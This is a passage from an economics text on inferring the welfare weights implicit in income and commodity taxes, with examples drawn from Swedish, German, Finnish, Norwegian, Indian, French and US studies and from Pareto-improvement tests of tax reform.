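Subtracting the same kind of term from the weight at each income also adds the participation decision to the continuous formula for the income tax. Bastani and Lundberg (2017), in *Political preferences for redistribution in Sweden*, did this with tax registers that cover about 300,000 people a year. They studied single people without children, aged 25 to 59, and counted income tax, value-added tax and the part of social security contributions that does not increase the payer's benefits.

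The calculations use an elasticity of taxable income of 0.2 for everyone. The participation elasticity starts at 0.2 for the lowest-earning fifth and falls in equal steps to zero for the highest, in line with a Swedish study that found stronger responses among people with low earning power. In the earlier low-income example, a participation elasticity of 0.2 would lower the weight from 1.08 to 0.88 if people lost half their pay when they took a job.

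Non-workers had high weights throughout, between 1.6 and 3.3. Low earners had small weights. In most years the weights then rose to a peak at about the 40th or 50th percentile and fell again. This peak was less clear in the late 1980s and early 1990s but later returned. The weights at the very top were negative.

Bastani and Lundberg infer that Swedish politicians regard people without work as deserving, unlike Americans, who tend to favour the working poor. But their group of non-workers includes everyone who earned less in a year than the after-tax welfare benefit, so it includes some people who worked for part of the year. In some years the group made up more than a third of the sample. The weight on this group also changed a good deal, mainly because of tax reforms and changes in how many people worked, while benefit levels stayed fairly stable.

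The hump depends partly on the assumed elasticities. If everyone lost half their pay on taking a job, the weight on the lowest fifth would still be 0.2 lower than the weight on the highest, because participation elasticities are assumed to fall with income. That assumption is reasonable, since the evidence supports larger responses at the bottom, but the Swedish government did not necessarily share it. When it evaluated its 2007 reforms, it used a single participation elasticity of 0.25, which would lower the weights in the middle by more than those at the bottom.

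### Eighteen countries

One country may redistribute more than another because its government values redistribution more, or because its people respond less to taxes, so redistribution discourages less work. Bargain, Dolls and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing Inequality Aversion across Countries When Labor Supply Responses Differ*, tried to separate these two explanations. They estimated labour-supply responses with the same method in 17 EU countries and the United States, then used the results to invert Saez's model. The policies date from 1998 to 2005, and the sample again consists of single adults without children.

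In every country, people responded more by entering or leaving work than by changing how much they earned, and this response was usually strongest in the lowest-paid groups. Average participation elasticities were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. The table gives the weights for six of the countries, with workers divided into fifths by pay.

| Country | Out of work | Lowest-paid fifth | Second fifth | Middle fifth | Highest-paid fifth |
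|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| France | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Italy | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| United Kingdom | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| United States | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The weights on the working poor are lowest where taxes and lost benefits take the largest share of pay from people who start a job. In the lowest-paid fifth, a Swede kept only 16 percent of that pay, while an American kept 82 percent.

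To compare countries, Bargain and colleagues summarise each set of weights in one number, γ, by fitting a curve in which the weight is proportional to 1/c^γ, where c is disposable income. If γ is zero, everyone's dollar counts the same, and if it is one, a person with twice the income gets half the weight. When they assumed the same elasticities for every country, γ ranged from below 0.25 in Greece to about 3 in Denmark.

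Allowing the elasticities to differ changed the order of the countries but left most of the differences in place. France moved down because redistribution there discourages little work, and Ireland moved up for the opposite reason. Three clusters remained: Denmark, Sweden and Belgium, with γ well above one; Britain, Ireland, Finland and most of continental Europe, with γ around one; and southern Europe, eastern Europe and the United States, with γ below one. Within a cluster, the estimates are often too imprecise to rank the countries.

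The results changed much more when Bargain and colleagues set the participation response to zero everywhere. Most of the differences between countries then vanished, though Belgium, Sweden, Denmark and to some extent the Netherlands still stood out. Generous benefits for non-workers imply that a government is strongly averse to inequality only if it knew the benefits would keep people out of work. Bargain and colleagues think that European governments may have underestimated this response when they designed the benefits.

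Some of the contrasts also come from differences in how many people are out of work. Austria gives non-workers a weight of 7.3 and Finland 1.9, yet workers' weights are between 0.6 and 0.8 in both countries. Only 4 percent of the Austrian sample had no job, against more than 20 percent of the Finnish one. Because the weights must average one, a smaller group of non-workers needs a larger weight to offset the low weights on workers. This also helps to explain why Sweden's non-workers get 6.1 here and at most 3.3 from Bastani and Lundberg, who put many more people in that group.

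A single value of γ also doesn't show the low weight on the working poor. In Sweden, the lowest-paid fifth of workers had only 19 percent more disposable income than people without jobs, but their weight was zero, compared with 6.1 for people without jobs. A smoothly falling curve can't fit that drop, and ordinary aversion to inequality would not explain it.

### Simulating the responses

In Saez's formula, people can enter a group only from the groups next to it or from not working. But a couple can drop several groups at once if one partner stops working, and a single person may go from full-time work to a small job. Isaak and Jessen avoid this restriction by simulating what each household would do. An early version, *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights* (Isaak and Jessen, 2023), simulates giving every household in one percentile of the German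 income distribution €100 a year, calculates the cost to the government, and repeats this for each percentile. The 2024 version uses tenths instead of percentiles and runs 40 simulations, one per tenth for each of four household types: singles and couples, with and without children.

Each simulation starts from a computer model of German taxes and benefits. For every household it gives the disposable income that would follow from working 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 45 hours a week, and for couples from each combination of the two partners' hours. Isaak and Jessen estimate from survey data how households trade income against leisure. If U_z is the estimated utility of option z, the probability that a household chooses it is

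P_z = exp(U_z) / Σ_j exp(U_j)

An extra €100 slightly raises the appeal of the options that put a household in the chosen tenth, so the household becomes more likely to choose them and less likely to choose the others. The total cost is the sum of the changes in tax and benefits over all households. If a million households each get €100 and the budget worsens by €190 million, the weight is 1.9. The calculation includes income effects, which Saez's formula leaves out.

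In the newest version, *Measuring Redistributive Preferences Implicit in Tax Policy*, Isaak and Jessen (2026) find that the German system implies a weight for the bottom tenth about three times that for the median household. The weights generally fall as income rises, though not at every step. At low and middle incomes, couples get clearly higher weights than singles. In the 2024 figures, at an income of €20,000 adjusted for household size, couples with children had a weight of 1.1 and lone parents 0.7.

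Couples get higher weights because they are more expensive to help. A tax cut for couples on modest incomes leads some better-off couples to reduce their earnings, often because the second earner works less or stops working. Saez's formula cannot show a general difference in weights between household types, because without income effects the weights within each type average one.

Isaak and Jessen also ran the formula and the simulation on the same sample of households. The next table compares the weights for childless households. Households in group 0 have no job, and groups 1 to 9 divide the working households of each type by gross income.

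| Group | Singles, formula | Singles, simulation | Couples, formula | Couples, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.11 | 3.57 | 4.44 | 5.15 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 0.72 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

For singles, the simulation raises the lowest weight from 0.25 to 0.54 and moves it up one group, to people who earn about €21,600 a year. For childless couples, the low point disappears, and the weights fall continuously from the lowest income group to the highest. The results change mainly because the simulation includes people with much higher incomes who cut their hours to qualify for help meant for the working poor. The government loses the considerable tax they were paying, which makes that help more expensive.

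Income effects account for some of the increase, because they make the simulated weights of all childless singles average about 1.4 instead of one. Rescaling the weights to average one would lower group 2's weight from 0.90 to about 0.65, still far above the formula's 0.25.

The simulation also has a weakness. In a model of this type, an option that becomes more attractive takes probability from all the others in proportion to how likely they were. Suppose a single man has a 70 percent probability of working full time, a 10 percent probability of working ten hours and a 20 percent probability of having no job. If working ten hours becomes more attractive, seven ninths of the increase in its probability must come from full-time work. Saez's formula rules out such large changes in hours, whereas the simulation makes them unavoidable, so the true weights on the working poor may lie between those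 the two methods produce.

### How low is the weight on the working poor?

Many studies find that the working poor get less weight than middle-income people. *Revealed preferences for redistribution and government's elasticity expectations*, by Kärkkäinen, found this in Finland among people without children. It also cites work by Blundell and colleagues in which lone mothers with low-paid jobs in Britain and Germany got much less weight than lone mothers without jobs. Jacobs and colleagues found a similar low point for the working poor in the Netherlands.

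The Finnish results depend heavily on the participation elasticity. In 2006, the lowest-paid fifth of workers had a small positive weight at an elasticity of 0.25 but a negative weight at 0.5. In 1995, their weight was negative even at 0.25, which would mean that a tax cut for these workers more than paid for itself.

However, the negative weight for 1995 is due to double counting. The group below the lowest-paid workers is people without jobs, so taking a job and moving up one group are the same move. Kärkkäinen subtracts a term for each, using the same elasticity. In 1995 a Finn who took a job in the lowest-paid group gave up about €7,300 in taxes and lost benefits and gained about €2,500. Multiplying the ratio of these amounts by the elasticity of 0.25 gives 0.73. Subtracting this once leaves a weight of about a third, after a small addition for people who move down from the next group,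 while subtracting it twice gives about −0.4.

Isaak and Jessen's formula weights contain the same error. Correcting it raises the weight on the lowest-paid German singles from 0.94 to about 1.14. The correction does not change the weight of 0.25 on the next group, where the two moves are different. Bargain and colleagues also treat the two elasticities as identical for the lowest-paid fifth, so their weights of zero for Sweden and Germany are probably too low.

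Even with the correction, the lowest-paid Finns got less weight than better-paid workers. In 1995 their weight was about a third, compared with almost 0.6 for the highest-paid fifth. By 2006 the two weights were closer, at about 0.6 and 0.7. Between those years, Finland increased its tax allowance for people in work several times and raised benefits for the unemployed only slowly, so taking a job paid better. Kärkkäinen attributes most of the change in the weights to such reforms, not to changes in wages or the population.

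The low weight on the working poor is therefore best established for single people in countries that withdraw benefits steeply when someone takes a job, where it appears with both the formula and the simulation. In Germany it also holds for lone parents. Their simulated weight falls to 0.50 at earnings of about €24,000, where the formula gives almost the same figure, and rises to about 0.7 at the top. The pattern is much weaker for couples. In the simulation, the weight dips only to 0.94 among German couples with children and does not dip among childless couples. Isaak and Jessen's 2023 draft attributes the dip in the population as a whole to couples with children, but their 2024 paper attributes it to singles.

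It is also not universal. In the United States, where non-workers without children receive little support and low earners lose little by taking a job, Bargain and colleagues find almost equal weights for all workers, and Hendren's weights fall steadily with income.

The finding that non-workers get a higher weight than low earners is more robust. It holds in every country that Bargain and colleagues studied, and for all four household types in Germany, whether Isaak and Jessen use the formula or the simulation. For childless Germans, the two methods also give gaps of roughly the same size once the formula's double counting is corrected. Single people without jobs get a little less than twice the weight of the lowest-paid single workers, and among couples the ratio is about 2.7.

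## Recovering weights from taxes on goods

An income tax can vary with what people earn, but the tax on a loaf of bread is the same whoever buys it. Governments can redistribute through taxes on goods only because rich and poor households buy different things. To recover welfare weights from these taxes, an analyst therefore has to know which households buy which goods.

### One equation for each good

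Suppose the government raises the tax on one good by a cent per unit. Ahmad and Stern assume that producers keep their prices fixed, so consumers pay the whole cent, and that people's incomes stay the same. A household that buys six units is then six cents worse off. It may switch to something else, but by the envelope theorem this does not change its loss to first order.

The effect on revenue is harder to work out. People buy less of the good, and they may also buy more or less of other taxed goods. A higher petrol tax, for example, may reduce car sales. If X_k is the total amount of good k that households buy and t_k is the tax on it in cents, one more cent of tax on good i raises revenue by

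r_i = X_i + t₁·ΔX₁ + t₂·ΔX₂ + … + t_n·ΔX_n

where ΔX_k is the resulting change in purchases of good k. At an optimum, this revenue must be worth exactly as much as what households lose. If household h buys x_hi units of good i and has welfare weight g_h, then

g₁·x_1i + g₂·x_2i + … + g_H·x_Hi = r_i

This has to hold for every good. Otherwise, raising a dollar through one tax does more weighted harm than raising it through another, and the government should lower the first tax and raise the second.

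The analyst needs a household expenditure survey, the tax on each good and an estimate of how total demand responds to prices. The analyst does not need to know how each household responds, because those responses affect revenue only through the total. As with the income tax, the analyst does not have to predict behavior under taxes that are not in force.

### Two goods and two households

Suppose a poor household buys 6 units of food and 1 of luxuries, and a rich household buys 4 units of food and 9 of luxuries. Ten units of each good are sold, so a tax rise of one cent would bring in 10 cents if nobody changed what they bought. In fact it brings in 9 cents on food and 7 cents on luxuries. The two equations are

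6·g_poor + 4·g_rich = 9

1·g_poor + 9·g_rich = 7

and the solution is 1.06 for the poor household and 0.66 for the rich one. The luxury tax loses more revenue to changes in behaviour than the food tax. A government would put up with that only if it cared less about the people who pay most of the luxury tax. If both taxes yielded 9 cents, both weights would be 0.9.

These weights do not average one, because this government cannot pay everybody the same amount. A dollar for the poor household counts 1.6 times as much as a dollar for the rich one.

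Now suppose the luxury tax is already so high that raising it by another cent brings in only 1 cent of revenue. Solving the equations again gives a weight of 1.54 for the poor household and −0.06 for the rich one. Taken literally, the negative weight means the government would pay a little to make the rich household poorer. But the government could make both households better off by cutting the luxury tax by one cent, which loses 1 cent of revenue, and raising the food tax by a ninth of a cent, which recovers it. The poor household would save 1 cent on luxuries and pay 0.67 cents more for food, so it would gain 0.33 cents. The rich household would save 9 cents and pay 0.44 cents more, so it would gain 8.56 cents.

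The reform works because cutting the luxury tax loses so little revenue that raising the food tax by one ninth as much makes up for it. A household gains if it buys more than one luxury for every nine units of food, and even the poor household buys one for every six.

### Either weights or a reform that harms nobody

Ahmad and Stern show that this connection is general. For any set of taxes on goods, exactly one of two statements is true:

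- Some set of non-negative welfare weights satisfies the equations for all the goods.
- Some small change in the taxes raises revenue without making any household worse off.

If a reform raises revenue and harms nobody, the government can use the revenue to cut the tax on something everyone buys, which makes everyone better off.

It is easy to see why both statements cannot be true at once. Let dt_i be the change in the tax on good i, and let L_h be what the whole reform costs household h. Multiplying each good's equation by dt_i and adding them all up gives

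g₁·L₁ + g₂·L₂ + … + g_H·L_H = extra revenue

If the reform harms nobody, none of the L's is positive. If the weights are also non-negative, the left side can't be positive, so the reform can't raise revenue. The proof that one of the statements must be true relies on the Minkowski–Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities.

With two goods, non-negative weights exist if the ratio of the two revenue yields lies between the ratios in which the two households buy the goods. In the example, with a yield of 9 cents on food, the yield on luxuries can be anything from 1.5 to 20.25 cents. The range is wide because the households buy the two goods in very different proportions. If the proportions were nearly the same, the range would be narrow, and even a modest difference between the taxes could imply a negative weight.

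### More households than goods

If there are as many groups of households as goods, the equations normally have exactly one solution, though it may include negative weights. They have no unique solution if two groups buy everything in the same proportions, since no tax on goods can then affect the groups differently.

There are usually far more households than goods, so many sets of weights fit the same taxes. Suppose we add a middle household to the example that buys 5 units of each good, and a tax rise of one cent now yields 14 cents on food and 12 cents on luxuries. The poor household's weight must then be 0.4 higher than the rich household's, but the middle household's weight can be anything from 0 to 2.32. At 0, the government doesn't care about the middle household at all, and at 2.32, it cares only about the poor and middle households.

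Ahmad and Stern suggest computing the highest weight a chosen household can have if the taxes are optimal. If that weight is zero, the taxes are optimal only for a government that does not care about that household. They also point out that dividing the population into more groups makes it easier to find non-negative weights. By the duality result, this makes it harder to find a reform that harms nobody.

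If there are more goods than groups, usually no set of weights fits the taxes exactly, so the analyst has to look for the set that fits best. The same is true when an analyst chooses to describe the weights of all households with a few parameters, as Christiansen and Jansen did in their study of Norway.

### Norway: a single measure of inequality aversion

Christiansen and Jansen used household purchases from a Norwegian expenditure survey of 1973 to examine the taxes in force in 1975. They assumed that the weight on each household follows the curve

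g_h = g₁ · (m_h/m₁)^(−e)

where m_h is the income of household h, m₁ is the income of a reference household, and e measures aversion to inequality. Bargain and colleagues later used the same kind of curve, with γ in place of e, to compare countries' income taxes. Christiansen and Jansen also estimated how the Norwegian taxes implicitly adjusted for differences between households, so that they could compare equivalent incomes instead of raw ones.

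Their method finds the value of e at which the existing taxes come closest to being optimal. *Inequality aversion for climate policy* (Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek, 2021) reviewed 24 studies that infer inequality aversion from actual or hypothetical choices. The Norwegian study and all but one of the others found positive values. Most studies of a country's whole tax system or income distribution put e between one and two.

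However, the results depend heavily on the assumed curve, which can't produce a negative weight and, with a positive e, can't give a richer household more weight than a poorer one. Schroyen and Aasness (2006), in *Marginal indirect tax reform analysis with merit good arguments and environmental concerns*, note that Christiansen and Jansen thereby assumed that no reform could have made everybody better off. Some value of e will always fit best, even if it fits badly. An estimate of e can therefore describe a tax system's general tilt towards the poor, but it is not evidence that the system is optimal for anyone.

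### India: no assumed pattern

Ahmad and Stern applied the same curve to Indian taxes for 1979–80, with e set at 0, 0.1, 1, 2 and 5. None of these values made the taxes optimal. Ahmad and Stern then dropped the curve and solved the equations directly.

Finding the tax on each good took a lot of work because India taxed many materials and components as well as finished goods. Ahmad and Stern used a table of flows between industries to calculate how much tax each final price contained. They did this for 89 groups of goods, then combined them into nine broader groups because estimates of how demand responds to prices existed only for those. The effective taxes ranged from a subsidy of about 5 percent of the price of cereals to taxes of 24 percent on clothing and 25 percent on fuel and light. To measure purchases, they used a 1973–74 survey that divided households into 28 groups by spending,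 and adjusted it to match total consumption in 1979–80.

To get as many equations as unknowns, they merged the 28 groups into nine. The next table gives the weights.

| Monthly spending per person (rupees) | Welfare weight |
|---|---|
| Under 25 | −126 |
| 25–32 | 171 |
| 32–40 | −54 |
| 40–45 | −438 |
| 45–55 | 241 |
| 55–70 | 34 |
| 70–90 | −81 |
| 90–150 | 19 |
| Over 150 | −4 |

The weight on people who spend 40 to 45 rupees a month is −438, and the weight on people who spend slightly more is 241. Ahmad and Stern allow that someone who strongly dislikes inequality might put a negative weight on the very rich, but here the poorest group has one of the most negative weights. They conclude that, if their model is right, the taxes were not optimal by anybody's standards. Bourguignon and Spadaro instead take the result to show that the tax authorities were not Paretian, which means that they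 gave some people negative weights. This treats the weights as the authorities' values, which is difficult to accept when the weights differ so much between neighbouring groups.

The most likely reason for the swings is that neighbouring groups buy goods in similar proportions. Suppose one household buys 60 units of food and 40 of clothing, another buys 59 and 41, and the true weight of each is one. If an analyst overestimates the revenue from the food tax by 2 percent, the calculated weights are 1.98 and 0.05. With nine groups, such errors can produce weights in the hundreds, so we can learn very little from the individual numbers in the table.

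The conclusion that the taxes could be improved for everyone does not depend on those numbers. Ahmad and Stern searched for such reforms directly, allowing the revenue from each good to change by at most one rupee. The reform that raised the most revenue without harming any of the nine groups included higher taxes on cereals, milk and meat, and lower taxes on sugar, clothing and fuel. It raised 0.32 rupees overall. When they searched again with all 28 groups, the gain fell to 0.21 rupees.

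A reform designed to help the poorest group as much as possible, without reducing revenue or harming anyone else, was quite different. With nine groups, it cut the tax on cereals and raised the tax on sugar. With 28 groups, it cut both, and raised the tax on fuel and light instead of cutting it. The Indian data therefore gave stronger support to the claim that better taxes existed than to any particular reform.

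Even that claim depends on the tax estimates. To test this, Ahmad and Stern replaced the estimated taxes with a uniform tax of 8.33 percent of every price, which would have raised the same revenue. The revenue yields changed by no more than 14 percent for any good, but no reform could help everyone any more, and all nine groups had a weight of 0.9167.

The weights are equal because an extra rupee of tax raises the same net revenue whichever good is taxed and whoever pays. When every price contains the same share of tax, people who switch from one good to another pay as much tax as before. A household that pays an extra rupee of tax has one rupee less to spend on everything else, so the government loses the 8.33 percent it would have collected on that rupee and keeps 0.9167 rupees. Uniform taxes on goods are therefore always consistent with a government that gives everyone the same weight,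 regardless of how demand responds.

Ahmad and Stern think it unlikely that India's taxes were uniform, since that would mean large errors in their estimates for cereals and clothing. But they could not easily calculate a margin of error for the taxes, so it is unclear how small an error could have overturned the result.

### Taxes with other purposes

Another difficulty for both studies is that governments tax some goods to reduce their consumption. An analyst who ignores this motive will mistake it for indifference or hostility towards the people who buy those goods.

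In the two-good example, suppose the luxury is alcohol and the tax on it is already so high that another cent would raise only 1 cent of revenue. Ignoring any other purpose of the tax gave the rich household a weight of −0.06. But if the government believes the extra cent would also prevent 6 cents of harm, the benefit on the right side of the equation is 7 cents instead of 1. The weights are then 1.06 and 0.66, as in the first version of the example. If poor households had bought most of the alcohol, ignoring the harm could have given them a negative weight.

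We can't tell from the taxes in this example which interpretation is correct, because there are two equations and three unknowns (the two weights and the value of the harm). The problem becomes solvable if the analyst has more goods than unknowns, which is another advantage of describing all the weights with a few parameters. Christiansen and Jansen estimated both the distributive weights and the social costs implicit in Norwegian taxes. In such a calculation, taxes on ordinary goods such as clothing can determine e. If the tax on alcohol, tobacco or petrol is higher than that value of e would justify, the difference measures how harmful the government considers the product.

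That difference may also arise because taxes on tobacco and petrol are convenient sources of revenue, or because the estimates of demand are wrong. If the analyst allows for the social costs of only certain goods, anything unusual about the taxes on those goods will look like a judgment about harm.

Schroyen and Aasness show how much these motives can matter. They studied Norwegian taxes in 1999, dividing goods into 14 categories and households into ten equal groups by standard of living. They estimated that a 1 percent rise in the price of alcohol and tobacco, 69 percent of which was tax, would reduce purchases by 0.75 percent. If a small rise in this tax cost buyers 100 kroner, the fall in sales of alcohol and tobacco alone would reduce the added revenue to about 48 kroner. Judged purely by what households want to buy, all ten groups would have gained from a lower tax on alcohol and tobacco,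 whichever other goods the government taxed more heavily to pay for it. By the duality result, no set of non-negative weights could then justify the taxes.

Schroyen and Aasness therefore added a merit-good motive, a government's belief that people overvalue or undervalue a product. They assume that the government values alcohol and tobacco a certain percentage less than consumers do. The government then considers a higher tax less harmful than consumers do, because it places less value on the alcohol and tobacco they give up. Paternalism of this kind also matters for the anti-poverty programme PROGRESA.

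Schroyen and Aasness chose the size of this discount by comparing the tax on alcohol and tobacco with the tax on health care. With a discount of up to 67 percent, all ten groups would still gain if the government lowered the first tax and raised the second. With a discount of more than about 78 percent, all of them would gain from the opposite change. They settled on 70 percent, which lies between these limits. The figure is therefore a kind of inverse estimate of how little the government must value drinking and smoking for these two taxes to be defensible together, and it is not independent evidence of what Norwegian politicians believed.

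To account for greenhouse gases, they added a term to the equation for each good, almost as if the environment were another household with its own weight. The term depends on how a tax rise changes emissions from everything people buy, including emissions from production and transport.

Even with both motives included, Schroyen and Aasness found a reform that would raise revenue without harming any of the ten groups or increasing emissions. It would cut taxes on alcohol and tobacco, electricity and private transport, and raise them on food, housing, health care and public transport. So even a government with these aims could have considered the 1999 taxes optimal only if it gave some groups a negative weight. But the model treats the roughly 200,000 households in each group as identical. With 100 groups instead of ten, they expect the chance of finding such a reform would be close to zero.

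If existing taxes are not optimal, an analyst may still learn something from how a government changes them. Christiansen, Jia and Thoresen (2021), in *Assessing income tax perturbations*, did this for Norwegian income tax cuts between 2016 and 2018. They calculated the level of inequality aversion at which the gain in efficiency would exactly offset the loss of equality. Anyone who supported the cuts on these grounds must have been less averse to inequality than that.

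A reform does not always set such a limit. In 2000, Norway's parliament voted to halve the value-added tax on food and extend the tax to most services. Schroyen and Aasness found that a small step in this direction would help the poorest seven of the ten groups, harm the richest three, and raise weighted welfare at every level of inequality aversion they tried, including zero. Support for the reform is therefore no evidence of how much the politicians cared about inequality. It does suggest a limit on how much weight they gave to the climate, because producing and distributing the additional food would increase emissions.

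## Negative weights and what they reveal

Several calculations so far have produced negative weights, for instance for the best-paid Swedes and for some of the poorest households in India. A weight of −0.5 means that the policy would be optimal only for someone who would give up 50 cents of public money to prevent that group from gaining a dollar. Few governments would admit to wanting that, so a negative weight needs explaining.

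### Taxes above the revenue-maximising rate

The weight on people in the top bracket, 1 − e·α·t/(1 − t), is negative exactly when the tax rate is higher than the revenue-maximising rate,

1/(1 + α·e)

With α at 1.5 and an elasticity of 0.25, this is about 73%.

Suppose the government taxes income above $500,000 at 80%. With α at 1.5, people in this bracket earn three times the threshold on average, or $1.5 million, and pay the top rate on $1 million of it. Cutting the rate to 79% saves them an average of $10,000 each. They also keep 21 cents of an extra dollar instead of 20, which is 5% more, so they raise their incomes by 1.25%, or $18,750. The government collects about $15,000 in tax on this extra income, so it gains about $5,000 per top earner after the cut. It can spend this money on everyone else, and the top earners are better off too. The 80% rate is optimal only for a government that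 puts a weight of −0.5 on them.

A cut from 60% to 59%, by contrast, lets top earners keep only 2.5 percent more of each extra dollar they earn, and the tax on their additional earnings recovers about $5,600 of the $10,000. Whether the cut is worth the remaining $4,400 depends on how much the government values an extra dollar going to top earners.

The same reasoning applies to a tax on any narrow band of income, with y·f(y)/(1 − F(y)) in place of α. If the rate in the band is above its revenue-maximising level, the average weight on everyone who earns more is negative.

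### The richest French taxpayers

Bourguignon and Spadaro found negative weights at the top in France, but only under some assumptions. They used a 1995 household budget survey and left out households that had no earnings or got more than a tenth of their income from other sources. This left 5,527 of the 10,214 households, including 963 single people. They tried elasticities of 0.1 and 0.5 because French estimates ranged from 0.1 or 0.2 for men to about 0.5 for married women. For each, they calculated the weights with and without health insurance contributions. Without the contributions, the marginal rate for single people rose from 18% at the lowest wages to 36% at the highest.

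Three of the four combinations gave positive weights that fell with income. The exception was an elasticity of 0.5 with health contributions counted as a tax, which gave the richest 5 percent of single people a negative weight. The average weight on everyone above a given wage turned negative lower down, at about the 92nd percentile, well below the top 2 or 3 percent, where the data were too thin to be reliable. By trial and error, Bourguignon and Spadaro found that negative weights appeared once the elasticity exceeded about 0.35 with health contributions counted, or 0.75 without them.

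The finding held under several changes to the method. With couples and families included, the average weight turned negative slightly lower, near the 90th percentile. With income effects, it turned negative only above the 95th. In Saez's model, where people decide whether to work, the best-paid tenth again had a negative weight at an elasticity of 0.5 but not at 0.1.

The revenue-maximising rate also depends on the shape of the top tail. At an elasticity of 0.5, an estimate by the economist Thomas Piketty implies a rate of 58.8%, just above the sample's highest marginal rate of 57%. The French statistics office estimated a thinner tail from tax returns, which implies a revenue-maximising rate of only 48 to 51%. These comparisons leave out value-added tax. Including it at the usual French rate of 19.6% would raise a marginal rate of 57% to 64%, which is above even the 58.8% implied by Piketty's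 estimate.

### Why a weight might be negative

The simplest explanation for a negative weight is that the analyst assumed too high an elasticity. Estimates for French taxable income averaged around 0.1, and at that level no weight is negative. A higher elasticity is more plausible for couples, because second earners respond more strongly to taxes.

The government may also have misjudged the elasticity. If officials thought it was 0.1 when it was really 0.5, they may have set a wasteful tax even though they gave everyone a positive weight. An analyst testing whether a tax is inefficient should therefore use the best available estimate of the elasticity, not the value the government assumed.

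A negative weight may also arise because the model leaves out something important. Bergstrom and Dodds (2026), in *A general theory of inverse welfare functions*, give an example in which people dislike inequality itself. Each person would pay $100 a year to lower the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 100, by one point. Moving from American to Swedish inequality would be worth about $1,000 a year to them. If top earners respond to a tax cut by earning more, inequality rises, which may hurt everyone else more than the extra revenue helps them. A government might then keep the 80% rate without wishing top earners any harm, but an analyst who ignored the dislike of inequality would find a negative weight.

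A government might also want the rich to be poorer, out of hostility or because it fears their political influence. We can't tell which from the tax schedule, and fear of their influence is again a concern about other people's welfare. It would be better evidence of hostility if a government kept a tax after its own officials had advised that cutting it would raise revenue.

Finally, the tax may be inefficient because nobody set it to maximise anything. Bourguignon and Spadaro conclude that the French government either believed that people respond little to taxes, put a negative weight on the rich, or did not optimise at all. They consider the last two more likely, since political forces shape real tax systems. This fits poorly with their earlier remark that the low elasticities were the most plausible, which they based on Guy Laroque's finding that French taxes in 1999 were below the revenue-maximising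 level.

### A test for the whole tax schedule

If the model and the elasticities are right, a negative weight means that the tax system could be better for everyone, whatever the government intended. So the weights are useful even to someone who has no interest in the government's values.

Ivan Werning developed a test of this kind in *Pareto Efficient Income Taxation* (2007). He asked whether a government could raise more revenue while leaving everyone at least as well off as under the existing tax, a question that can be answered without choosing a social welfare function. His analysis assumed a particular form of utility function and left out the decision whether to work. *Pareto-Improving Tax Reforms and the Earned Income Tax Credit* (Bierbrauer, Boyer and Hansen, 2023) develops a test that requires fewer assumptions.

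Their test uses the reform from which the income tax formula came, a higher marginal rate in a narrow band at income y that costs everyone above the band one dollar. Let N(y) be the revenue from this reform, after people have responded, divided by the whole population. If everyone keeps working and there are no income effects,

N(y) = 1 − F(y) − R(y)

where R(y) is, as before, the revenue lost because people in the band earn less.

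Bierbrauer and colleagues prove that no small reform is a Pareto improvement if, and only if, N(y) meets three conditions:

- It is never below zero.
- It is never above one.
- It never rises with income.

If N(y) is below zero, the tax rate at y is above its revenue-maximising level, and cutting it would raise revenue. If N(y) is above one, the government can collect one more dollar from everyone above y and give more than a dollar to every person in the population, including those who paid. This can happen only if the government subsidises work so heavily that it saves money when people earn less.

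To see why N(y) must not rise with income, suppose it is 0.50 at $20,000 and 0.52 at $30,000. The government can then lower the marginal rate at $20,000 and raise it at $30,000, so that everyone in between pays a dollar less and nobody pays more. The first change loses 50 cents per person in the population and the second gains 52 cents, so the government has 2 cents per person left over.

If a tax schedule is optimal, N(y) equals the combined weight of everyone above y, as a share of the population's total. In the example, people between $20,000 and $30,000 therefore have a combined weight of 0.50 − 0.52, or −0.02. N(y) meets all three conditions exactly when no group has a negative weight.

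Economists already knew that a negative weight points to a possible Pareto improvement. Bierbrauer and colleagues added the converse, that if no weight is negative, no small reform can make some people better off and nobody worse off. Their result for income taxes parallels Ahmad and Stern's for taxes on goods. An analyst can also limit the search to simple reforms, because if any small reform is a Pareto improvement, then so is some reform that changes the marginal rate in only one or two bands.

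### The US earned income tax credit

Bierbrauer and colleagues used their test to study the US earned income tax credit, which began in 1975 for working parents. The credit added 10 cents to each dollar earned up to $4,000 a year, for a maximum of $400. It then shrank by 10 cents for each dollar earned above $4,000 and ran out at $8,000. The credit therefore lowered marginal tax rates by 10 percentage points on earnings below $4,000 and raised them by 10 points between $4,000 and $8,000.

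Congress wanted to help people out of a "poverty trap". Welfare programmes had become more generous in the 1960s, but they withdrew benefits so quickly as earnings rose that many single parents faced marginal rates above 70%. Bierbrauer and colleagues reconstructed the 1974 taxes and benefits for single parents with two children in California, and took the distribution of earnings from a national survey. They set the elasticity of earnings at 0.33 and the average participation elasticity at 0.58, an estimate based on the 1975 reform itself.

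They found that N(y) was negative between about $1,500 and $5,400, so cutting marginal rates in that range would have paid for itself. N(y) also rose between $5,000 and $6,000, which meant a reform with the same shape as the tax credit could have been a Pareto improvement. This second finding holds even if taxes have no effect on whether people work, which is reassuring because estimates of this response for single mothers range from very small to more than one.

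The actual credit raised nobody's taxes, so it would have been a Pareto improvement if it had paid for itself. It did not pay for itself at a participation elasticity of 0.58, but it would have at an elasticity above 0.84. The credit covered too narrow a range of incomes. Marginal tax rates on incomes between $4,000 and $5,400 were already so high that cutting them would have raised revenue, but the credit increased them further.

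The best reform would have lowered marginal rates between $1,246 and $5,748 and raised them between $5,748 and $10,250. For each percentage point of change in the rates, it would have left $12.60 (about $71 in 2021 prices) to give to each single parent. For childless single people, the best reform would have left about one cent. In 1979 Congress extended the credit with a tax cut for incomes between $4,000 and $10,000, which went in a Pareto-improving direction.

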